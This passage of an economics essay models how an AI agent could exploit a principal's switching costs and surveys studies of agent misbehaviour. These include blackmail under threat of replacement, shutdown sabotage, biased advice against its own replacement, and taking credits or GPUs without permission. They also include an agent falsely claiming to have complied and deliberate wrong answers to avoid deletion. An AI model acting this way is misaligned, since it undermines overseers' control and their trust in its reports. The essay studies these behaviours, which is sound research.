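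Options are an awkward measure of hidden pay because companies disclose them, and because the standard formula values an option more highly when the share price is more volatile. Kuhnen and Zwiebel therefore also looked at backdating, in which a company pretends that it granted options on an earlier day when the share price was lower. Shareholders could not see this at the time. Gains from backdating also rose with noise, by about $210,000 against an average of $440,000. Executives with an MBA presumably had better outside offers, so they should have been more likely to benefit from backdating, but they were less likely to. Kuhnen and Zwiebel also couldn't count pet projects, which may be the most expensive kind of hidden pay, and they accept that other theories could explain some of their results.

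### The threshold for an AI agent

The same reasoning can be used to estimate an AI agent's bargaining position. A year ago, an insurer compared two agents for its claims work, found them equally good and chose one. Since then its staff have corrected that agent's mistakes, written instructions for it and connected it to their records. It now yields $100,000 a month after fees, while the other agent would yield $92,000 if it started today. Switching would cost $240,000 in new connections, testing and lost time, or $10,000 a month over the 24 months the insurer expects to use a new agent.

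If the incumbent takes *t* a month, the insurer keeps 100 − *t*. A newcomer would leave it with 92 − 10 = 82. The insurer does better to keep the incumbent as long as *t* is no more than 18. In general, the threshold is

*T* = (*v* − *u*) + *K* ÷ *H*,

where *v* is what the incumbent yields, *u* is what a newcomer would yield, *K* is the cost of switching and *H* is the number of months over which the insurer spreads it. This is Kuhnen and Zwiebel's *μ* + *s*, with *μ* at 8 and *s* at 10.

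Since the agents started out equally good, the 8 comes entirely from what the insurer has put into the relationship, and the whole 18 is an appropriable quasi-rent. If the incumbent had been better by 3 from the start, 3 of the 18 would have been a return to its ability, which it could have claimed even from a customer who had put nothing into the relationship. Whether the agent takes the 18 as computing power, access or freedom from checks, the insurer loses 18, but the agent may gain much less.

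If the two sides bargained and split the surplus equally, the agent would get 9. It couldn't get more without the insurer's consent, and the insurer could hold out because the agent gains nothing until they agree. If the agent instead takes unilaterally, it needs no consent, and the insurer can respond only by switching, which makes the insurer worse off unless the agent has taken more than 18. The agent can therefore take up to 18 without negotiating, twice what it would get from an equal split.

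The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| The insurer would use the newcomer for only 12 months | 8 + 20 = 28 |
| The newcomer catches up steadily over the 24 months | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| A better model comes out that would yield 105 from the start | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| The newcomer would itself take 5 a month | 13 + 10 = 23 |
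| The incumbent has raised the switching cost to 360 | 8 + 15 = 23 |

Rapid AI development may raise the threshold, because the insurer has less time to recover the cost of switching before newer models arrive, but it may also lower the threshold, because the next model may be good enough to justify switching. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) studies how fast versions of a model lose value on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many models. Its estimates apply to buyers who can leave, and it predicts that businesses with tested connections to a model will switch more slowly.

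If the newcomer would also take 5 a month, as a copy of the incumbent might, the insurer has less reason to switch. An incumbent can also raise the threshold, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Suppose it spends 30 of the insurer's budget on converting the claims files to a format that only it handles well, and this adds 120 to the cost of switching. It can then take another 5 a month for 24 months, which would bring the insurer's total loss to 150, including the 30 spent on conversion.

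The cost of switching differs greatly between uses. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4 per cent of 170 active users of chat assistants said they used two or more, so an assistant that began to take surplus from them would soon lose their business. Agents that work inside an organisation are harder to replace. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a coding model that takes over a task halfway through has to continue from another model's hypotheses, habits and dead ends. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), stored memory can make leaving a provider harder even as model prices fall. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will increasingly carry out migrations themselves, by matching data formats and testing the new connections. If the new agent could do most of the migration, the 240 might fall to a small sum.

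Market prices are a poor guide to these costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter covering May to September 2025, in which closed models handled roughly 80 per cent of the text at $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of words). Open models with about 90 per cent of their performance cost $0.23. The paper interprets the price gap as what buyers pay for reliability and to avoid migrating. But switching is easy on OpenRouter, so buyers may have been paying for the better performance.

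### When the principal can't measure or won't act

The insurer doesn't know how much the agent is taking or exactly how much a new agent would yield. These two unknowns can have opposite effects on how much the agent can take before it is replaced.

The agent can take more if the insurer can't judge its work well. Suppose the insurer attributes only a quarter of any shortfall to the agent and blames the rest on an unusual run of claims. An unexpected hidden take of 8 then lowers its estimate of the agent by 2, and the further loss it would knowingly accept falls from 18 to 16. The agent could therefore cost the insurer a total of 24 a month for a time. If the insurer never notices the shortfall, the threshold doesn't limit the take, because it covers only losses the insurer can weigh against the cost of leaving.

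How long this lasts depends on how fast the insurer learns. *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman, 2025) estimates that the boards of North American firms learn slowly, with about 40 per cent of their initial uncertainty about a chief executive's quality remaining after he has spent 15 years in the job. An agent that settles thousands of claims a month produces far more evidence than an executive, but the insurer learns from it only if someone checks the settlements.

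The agent may take less if it doesn't know when the insurer will replace it. Suppose the insurer's estimate of the threshold could be wrong by up to 6 in either direction, with every error equally likely. The take at which the insurer replaces the agent could then be anywhere between 12 and 24.

| Monthly take | Chance of keeping its place | Expected take |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 12 |
| 15 | 75% | 11.25 |
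| 18 | 50% | 9 |
| 21 | 25% | 5.25 |

An agent that behaved as if it were maximising its expected take would stop at 12. Kuhnen and Zwiebel likewise expect managers, particularly those with the most to lose, to be more cautious when they can't predict what shareholders will tolerate.

The insurer might try to limit what the agent takes by announcing that it will replace any agent that takes more than 5. But if the agent takes 12, the insurer keeps 88 by doing nothing and 82 by carrying out the threat. An agent that can work this out has no reason to believe a threat to replace it for taking less than 18, unless the insurer has some further reason to accept a loss, such as wanting to influence how its other agents behave. If the agent takes more than 18, the insurer does better by replacing it, so an agent that mistook the threat for a bluff would lose its place.

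However, boards don't always replace a chief executive when they should. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, found that boards behave as if replacing one costs shareholders at least $200 million, and that most of this is reluctance rather than a real cost. Lyman puts the real cost at 0.7 per cent of a firm's assets (about $15 million for the median firm), but finds that boards act as if it were 4.4 per cent (about $97 million). Remesal (2018), using another model of executives' incentives, estimated a replacement cost of 3.4 per cent of assets. Lyman suggests that directors may be reluctant because they are friends with the executive or don't want to admit that they hired the wrong person.

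These studies infer boards' reluctance from how seldom they fire anyone, so the estimates will include any real cost that the models leave out. Still, the managers who chose the insurer's agent may also want to avoid admitting a mistake. If they treat the switching cost as 480 instead of 240, they will keep the agent until it takes 8 + 20 = 28, even though the insurer would gain by switching once it takes more than 18.

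### Is this only moral hazard?

An economist could accept all these figures and still argue that the agent's take is ordinary moral hazard, which needs no sunk investment, rather than hold-up. Kuhnen and Zwiebel acknowledge that in their own model the choice of hidden pay is "technically no different from any standard hidden moral hazard action".

Alchian and Woodward trace hold-up to specific resources and moral hazard to plastic ones, which leave their user many choices. Plasticity causes moral hazard only when monitoring is also expensive. Cash is extremely plastic because it can buy almost anything, but records make it easy to track. An oil well is a risky investment but hardly plastic, because its owner can do little with it except pump.

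Alchian and Woodward list software creation, law and engineering among the activities they consider especially plastic. They would therefore expect trouble with a coding agent even if its customer could leave at any time. Peter Klein's distinction between assets specific to a use and assets specific to a customer helps to identify dependence. A machine that makes only one type of screw is specific to a use, but if many customers want that screw, it is not specific to any of them. An agent trained to settle insurance claims is likewise specific to a use. Only the part of its value that comes from knowing one insurer's files and staff can support hold-up of that insurer.

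The two problems often occur together. Lyman breaks down the pay of the most able fifth of chief executives, who receive $6.37 million a year on average. They could earn about $3.2 million of that elsewhere. They receive another $2.02 million because boards can't observe what they do, $907,000 because of entrenchment, and $249,000 because of the real cost of finding a successor. For the least able fifth, entrenchment adds only $45,000.

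An agent's take can likewise include both slack and quasi-rent. Slack is what the agent would take from any principal who couldn't see what it was doing. Quasi-rent is what the principal could detect and would refuse if it could easily leave. Both cost the insurer money, but the natural response to slack is better monitoring, while the natural response to quasi-rent is to make leaving easier.

### Making it cheaper to leave

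One way to separate them is to change only the cost of switching. Suppose the insurer converts its records to a standard format and tests a second agent on them, so that switching costs 48 instead of 240. Spread over 24 months, 48 is 2 a month, so the threshold falls to 8 + 2 = 10.

| | Switching costs 240 | Switching costs 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 18 | 10 |
| Agent takes all it can | 18 | 10 |
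| Agent gets an equal split | 9 | 5 |
| Agent takes 12 that nobody can see | 12 | 12 |

If the take shrinks when the switching cost falls, it was quasi-rent; if not, it was slack, since the insurer would not knowingly accept a loss of 12 when it could leave for 10. A company with many similar offices could test this by making switching cheap in a randomly chosen subset and keeping the same agent, tasks and checks in all of them. The agent would have to know about the change, or the offices would have to be willing to act on it. Otherwise, even a take that depended entirely on high switching costs might not shrink.

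The test can also miss quasi-rent. An agent that takes 6 a month has no reason to take less when the limit falls from 18 to 10, because 6 is below both. Cutting the switching cost further wouldn't reveal the quasi-rent either while the incumbent still yields 8 more than a newcomer, because the limit would stay at 8 or above.

A more serious problem is that slack may shrink as well. Fear of replacement discourages hidden taking as much as open taking, and it grows as replacement gets cheaper. In Kuhnen and Zwiebel's model, managers who are already fairly secure take more hidden pay as the cost of removing them rises. Lyman's $907,000 arises in a related way, because boards that are slow to fire have to offer more performance pay to get the same effort. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) builds a similar effect into a model of companies that buy AI systems. It divides a buyer's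 recourse against the vendor by one plus the switching cost, so lowering that cost from 4 to 1 raises the recourse from a fifth of its full strength to a half.

The evidence from takeover laws is ambiguous for the same reason. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that wages rose and productivity fell when managers became harder to remove, which resembles the insurer's experiment in reverse. They regard the threat of a takeover as a check on moral hazard, and moral hazard is enough to explain their results.

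The insurer could solve this problem by varying the checks as well as the switching cost. In some offices, an independent examiner would review all the agent's work and report the losses to the manager. If the agent keeps taking in those offices, and takes more where switching is expensive, the reason can't be that nobody noticed. If the take disappears when someone examines the work, it was slack, even if it had also varied with the switching cost. The insurer would have to make sure that the new record format didn't also make the agent's work easier to check, because that would change both conditions at once.

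## Do AI agents seek these things and exploit dependence?

The insurer's experiment needs one agent and many offices with different switching costs. Existing tests of AI agents cover parts of this. One puts agents on both sides of a deal to see whether they exploit a partner who has already spent money. Most others test whether an agent protects its position or takes resources when its principal wants something else. These are separate questions, because an agent could bargain ruthlessly for its principal while seeking nothing for itself.

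### A hold-up game between AI agents

In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play a game much like the story of the printing press. A seller has a unit that only one buyer wants. Before they settle a price, the seller can spend $8,000 adapting the unit to the buyer's site, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer can see whether the seller adapted the unit, but no court could verify this, so a contract can't make the price depend on the adaptation.

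The seller has no other customer and the unit has no salvage value, so once the seller has spent the $8,000, any price it hoped to get is an appropriable quasi-rent. If the buyer offers $1,000, the seller loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing. A seller who foresees this will not adapt the unit, even though doing so would add $12,000 of value at a cost of $8,000.

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They played 1,440 games under five sets of terms, with each model as both buyer and seller. In 2011, Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published a laboratory experiment in which people played under four of those five sets of terms, with the same numbers in euros.

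| Terms | What happens after the seller decides whether to adapt | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common, non-binding price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes through at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% (no buyer signed) |
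| Binding option | The buyer may buy at $15,000; otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at $15,000 or name a different price | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents did what game theory predicts for players who care only about profit. Under the binding option, the buyer will pay $15,000 for a unit worth $22,000 but not for one worth $10,000, so the seller adapts and makes $7,000. Under the renegotiable option, the buyer can ignore the $15,000 and offer almost nothing, so the seller doesn't adapt. People behaved differently, and Hoppe and Schmitz think this is because a price in a contract affects what each side feels entitled to, even when it isn't binding. Hart and Moore's wedding caterer example is based on the same idea. A seller who expected $15,000 may angrily refuse $1,000, and a buyer who fears this will offer more.

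Since no seller adapted under the renegotiable option, the games could not show how a buyer would treat a seller that had adapted. Yao and colleagues therefore told newly started buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit. None of them offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000. Opus buyers that had already played the opening of the game offered at least $8,000, the cost of adapting, in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. The researchers also made low offers to 768 seller agents that had supposedly adapted, and all of them accepted. The resentment that may protect human sellers was missing, except that Opus sellers sometimes refused an offer of zero, when they had no money to lose by refusing.

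The sellers' choices barely changed when the researchers removed the instruction telling each agent to maximise its firm's profit, so that instruction alone does not seem to explain these results. The choices also did not change when the researchers described the deal in ordinary business language, without payoff formulas or any mention of profit. One Opus seller explained its refusal to adapt by writing that the $8,000 "is sunk and earns me nothing back". Across all the versions, two of the 5,194 sellers that had neither a binding option nor a price they could set themselves chose to adapt.

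The agents responded to the option price rather than just following a rule that options are safe. When Yao and colleagues changed the price so that adapting would lose money, 184 of 185 sellers declined to adapt. Whichever side had the final say on the price took nearly all the surplus. When there was no contract and the seller could name the price, every seller adapted and then asked for $21,000 or $22,000.

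This is strong evidence that current agents can recognise a sunk investment and exploit it. It comes from single encounters with one final offer, so the agents had no reputation to lose and no chance to negotiate. They also knew from the rules exactly how exposed the other side was, which an agent in an office would have to work out.

The game gives no evidence that agents exploit dependence for their own ends. Each agent handled sales or procurement for a named firm, even in the runs that never mentioned profit. When a buyer agent paid $1,000 for a $22,000 unit, its firm kept the other $21,000, so this was ordinary hold-up between two companies that bargained through software.

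### Threats against replacement

The best-known evidence that an AI agent might demand something for itself is Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. It tested 16 models as agents in fictional companies. In some scenarios the agent found emails about a plan to replace it, and some models responded with blackmail. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful behaviour even when the agent's goals did not conflict with the company's. A conflict of goals alone was also enough to make models leak confidential documents. Instructions forbidding such behaviour made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

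The models may have been playing a part. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) warn in *Instrumental Choices* that fictional, high-stakes tests can make this hard to distinguish from a real tendency. Claude Opus 4's comments suggest that it wasn't simply playing along with a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that it was being evaluated. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs might explain part of the gap.

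Blackmail is an explicit demand, and the agent stood to gain continued operation, a form of autonomy. But this is not hold-up, because the agent's leverage came from a secret. It could have made the same threat on its first day, before the company had built anything around it.

### Refusing to shut down

In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, first released in 2025, models working through a series of maths problems learned partway that they were about to be shut down. Some sabotaged the shutdown and kept working. They made no demands, but they took time that nobody had granted them.

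Critics replied that the instructions were ambiguous because they told the models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In a follow-up, the models complied every time once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that ambiguity can explain much of the behaviour. However, Zhang and colleagues note that in the original researchers' own tests, stronger instructions reduced sabotage in most models without eliminating it.

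Even on the critics' account, a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems does so for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot, which can't win if someone switches it off. But that motive ends once the problems are finished, so it gives the model no reason to entrench itself. The experiments also didn't vary how much anyone needed the model.

Models may also protect other AI systems. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers from two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to keep the other model running. A company might therefore have trouble using one agent to retire another, but the models in the study gained nothing for themselves by protecting the other model.

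### Do models have lasting preferences?

An agent with lasting aims of its own should show some consistency in its preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 models. They described 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to choose one of two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

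They then fitted a standard statistical model of choice to the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average value *μ*ₓ to the model and a variance *σ*ₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time. The formula fitted larger models' answers more closely. The largest models also contradicted themselves, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1 per cent of the sets of three that the researchers checked.

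The models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, though this preference did not increase with model size. Most larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist retraining. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave considerable weight to the distant future when it chose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later. An agent would need such a long horizon to benefit from entrenching itself, but being patient about hypothetical money is very different from planning to become indispensable.

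Hadfield and Koh cite work by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences. The question format is another reason for caution, because a model may answer consistently when it has to pick A or B but act differently when it has tools and a job to do. The study did not test whether a model would demand or take anything from someone who depended on it.

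### Advice about one's own replacement

A principal might ask its agent whether to upgrade to a newer one. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models this question twice with the same test scores, telling each model first that it was the system in use and then that it was the proposed replacement. The replacement always had a higher average score, by up to five percentage points. The researchers counted the cases in which a model advised against the upgrade in the first role and for it in the second.

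Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models reversed their advice in this way more than 40 per cent of the time. The rate was 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models often objected that switching would be costly or risky when they were cast as the system in use, though the scenario included no such costs. They called the same costs negligible when cast as the replacement.

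This matters because a principal may rely on its agent to estimate the switching cost. If the insurer's agent reported double the true figure, the replacement threshold would rise from 18 to 28 a month, just as it did when reluctant managers overstated the cost to themselves. The agent would not yet have demanded or taken anything, but it could then take more without being replaced.

Some reluctance to upgrade is sensible when the gain is small, and models that judged the same choice as outsiders often preferred to keep the old system too. But the outsiders' verdicts were closer to those the models gave when playing the replacement than to those they gave when playing the system in use, so most of the distortion came from playing the system in use. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two points better, which is when an excuse for not upgrading is easiest to believe.

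The weakness of this design is that the "self" being protected was a role the researchers had just assigned. A model may simply argue for whichever side it is given. Telling one Qwen model to put the company's interests first cut its rate from 76.6 to 48.3 per cent, which suggests that part of the bias came from arguing for the assigned side. But the rate was still 32.1 per cent when the prompt told the model to accept replacement.

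Migliarini and colleagues also used real model names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as itself, backed replacement by Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials, but by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. An agent trying to survive should resist both, so this looks more like bias towards a vendor's products. We can't tell from the study whether the bias comes from the training data or from deliberate tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, usually accepted replacement, sometimes by models with lower scores, so its low rate of reversal may reflect deference more than good judgement.

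### Taking computing power and money

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid dramatic scenarios by giving ten models seven routine office tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, the shortcut was to move cloud credits from another team's budget without the finance department's approval. In another, it was to run a job through an account with priority access to processors that the agent had no permission to use.

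The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the official procedure could not finish the job, shortcuts rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In the versions that allowed the shortcut, models used it less when it didn't help with the task.

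This pattern suggests the models took resources to get the work done. A later review confirmed 83 cases as attempts to complete the task, and in 74 of them the agent had tried the official route first. One model, GLM-5.1, was 500 credits short and took them from another team, saying that finance would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and stopped. A few agents concealed what they had done, and one described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance.

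These agents took what they needed without asking, but they used it for the principal's task. The tasks were short and the agents had no role afterward, so they had little to gain from extra resources. The study therefore can't rule out that an agent in a long-term role would behave worse.

In a case outside any such test, an agent diverted computing power for its own use. A research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training a coding agent called ROME when the company's firewall detected suspicious activity. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the team first took this for an ordinary security breach, then traced it to the model, which had diverted processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. The task neither requested nor required this, according to the team's paper, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's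 *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. The team ruled out manipulation by an outsider, according to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*.

According to Tom's Hardware, the likely cause is that training by trial and reward led the agent to explore actions nobody had foreseen. If so, the mining may have been a stray habit with no further aim, like the boat that circled for points. It was silent taking, and it raised the developers' costs. But it happened during training, before any customer relied on ROME, so it can't show whether an agent takes more from people who depend on it.

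### Giving up access in current models

The *SurvAIval* experiments come closest to the case of a principal who wants to restrict an agent. Zhang and colleagues wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated human leaves an agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown, handing work to a successor or reporting its own mistakes. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent finds that its dose checks are faulty, and filing the necessary report will get it deactivated. The researchers tested 15 models, including several released in 2026. They used an AI judge to rate how far each agent resisted, and fixed rules to check the logs for whether the necessary step had happened.

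Agents resisted in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs, and in 70 per cent of those the step the principal wanted never happened. Resistance was most common, at 69 per cent, when the principal wanted the agent to give up access or computing power, and all 15 models resisted this at least some of the time. This finding matters because access and computing power are among the things an agent could most easily take from its principal. Requests to accept shutdown, the focus of earlier research, met only middling rates of resistance.

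The main scenarios combined eight pressures that the researchers expected to encourage resistance, such as permanent deletion and the absence of any reviewer, so the figures do not estimate how often agents misbehave at work. "Resistance" also includes mild protest followed by compliance. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates, 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of those cases it handed the decision back to the human, which many principals would welcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in 64 per cent of runs and was much more likely to mislead the human or interfere directly. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in only 4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol generally objected openly or delayed, without deception.

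Most of the resistance involved no explicit demand. In 35 per cent of cases the agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9 per cent it falsely claimed to have taken it. A manager who read only the conversation would often have believed that the agent had complied.

Several comparisons suggest that the agent's behaviour sometimes depended on what would happen to it. In one scenario, the agent deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to its deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. When a restricted mode replaced permanent deletion, the share of runs in which resistance blocked the necessary step fell from 24 to 12 per cent.

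Other comparisons suggest that agents resist out of concern for people or for the work. Agents that had to delete their own memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary software tool as when it would remove the agent itself.

### Does dependence make agents take more?

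An agent that exploits dependence should behave differently towards a principal who could easily do without it. Few of these studies varied that.

| Evidence | Explicit demand or silent taking? | Did dependence vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Explicit price offers, on behalf of a firm | Yes, the seller either had or had not sunk $8,000 |
| Anthropic's agentic misalignment study | Explicit threats, and some silent leaks | No |
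| Shutdown-resistance experiments | Silent taking of extra running time | No |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Neither; stated choices only | No |
| Migliarini and colleagues | Neither; biased advice | Only through how much better the replacement was |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Silent taking, for the assigned task | No |
| The ROME incident | Silent taking | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly silent, with some open objection | Partly |

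Zhang and colleagues found that agents obstructed more when the principal had less to fall back on. In the main version of 12 scenarios, the fallback had only about a 30 per cent chance of covering the work if the agent stopped, and resistance blocked the necessary step in 24 per cent of runs. With a reliable fallback, such as a manual routine that staff had rehearsed, that share fell to 16 per cent.

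Hold-up would predict this, but so would an agent trying to keep a service running. The reasons the agents gave favour the second explanation. With a reliable fallback, fewer agents said they resisted because of the task, while the number that cited their own fate did not change. But these stated reasons aren't fully trustworthy. One model, gpt-oss-120b, resisted in 79 runs. In 35 of them, its private reasoning was mainly about its own survival, and it told the human so in only 17 of those.

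The researchers also changed what the scenario said about alternatives. In one version no alternative came close to the agent, and in the other the principal had already licensed a better successor. This is closer to the insurer's position, because a principal with a better agent available has little reason to tolerate obstruction. Blocking fell by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

In both comparisons, the principal had invested nothing in the agent that it would lose by leaving. A closer test would give an agent a computing allowance that it could exceed without asking. In half the runs, the agent's files would show that the company had spent a year fitting its systems around the agent. In the other half, they would show that an equally good agent could start the next day. If the agent exceeded its allowance more in the runs where the company had adapted its systems, and the extra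 computing power did not help with the task, it would be taking more because the company could not easily leave.

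## Do people give AI agents more as they come to rely on them?

An agent that never asks for anything could still receive more and more from its users, either because they fear what would happen if they withheld something or because giving up the agent would be worse for them than giving it more. In both cases, the agent gains surplus because its users depend on it.

But people also give agents more freedom when the agents do good work, and companies keep old products going when customers want them. Earned trust is therefore the obvious alternative to reliance as an explanation. To tell the two apart, we have to ask what the principal would do if the agent were easy to replace. She would give it the same permissions as before if it had earned her trust, but fewer if she had been giving way because she relied on it. Asking whether she behaved sensibly can't separate the two explanations, because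 it is often sensible to give way to an agent that would be hard to replace.

### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have every action approved automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

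Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions behind them (a turn is one stretch of work between starting and stopping). Anthropic thinks that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent, though they may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

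The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. Anthropic measured turn length by calendar date, so the data don't show that individual users left the agent alone for longer as they got used to it. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Growing trust could also have contributed, as could growing dependence or more ambitious projects.

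The best evidence for earned trust comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that people with more expertise in a subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. If dependence drove delegation, we might expect experts to delegate less, since they could presumably do more of the work themselves. But they may get more work per instruction because they write better instructions.

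The comparison between new and experienced users may overstate the effect of experience. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start.

The users decided how much to approve, and they gained time as the agent gained autonomy. Of the times Claude stopped work, 12 per cent were to get missing credentials or access and 11 per cent were to get approval. These are ordinary requests for an agent with a job to finish. They would matter for hold-up if users who had built more around the agent granted them more readily, whether or not the job needed them.

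### When approval becomes a habit

A user may also stop checking because checking is tedious. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users to approve each action. An automated check now reviews the actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude put to them. Anthropic concluded that many people were clicking through the requests without reading them.

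It tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

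Nobody becomes locked in to an agent during a single session, so reliance can't explain that decline. Earned trust might explain a little of it, because fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next will be harmless. But a tester who had read the command would have seen the danger. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result.

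If people catch so little, they may lose almost nothing by giving up the approvals. According to Anthropic's figures, users who accept the new default are better protected and interrupted less often. They have less control over the agent, but the automated check can still stop it. Anthropic made the decision, and nothing in its account suggests that Claude asked for the change.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

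Anthropic has also delegated much of its own work to Claude. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models rated how much of each piece of work Claude had led. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reported that the share was 1 per cent in March and that the company used a scale developed by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

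Having models rate their own contribution is a weak point, since their ratings could be too high or too low. An outside check by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has not resolved this. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

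Anthropic had good reason to delegate more to AI. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers. The systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test was too easy to be useful. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

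They also found signs of growing dependence. By August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with too much to follow leaves more of the real decisions to the agent. Anthropic was also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. If fewer people learn to do the work without AI, going back will become harder.

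KSL reports that Anthropic used software to screen every action before an agent carried it out. In August, according to the story, the software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions.

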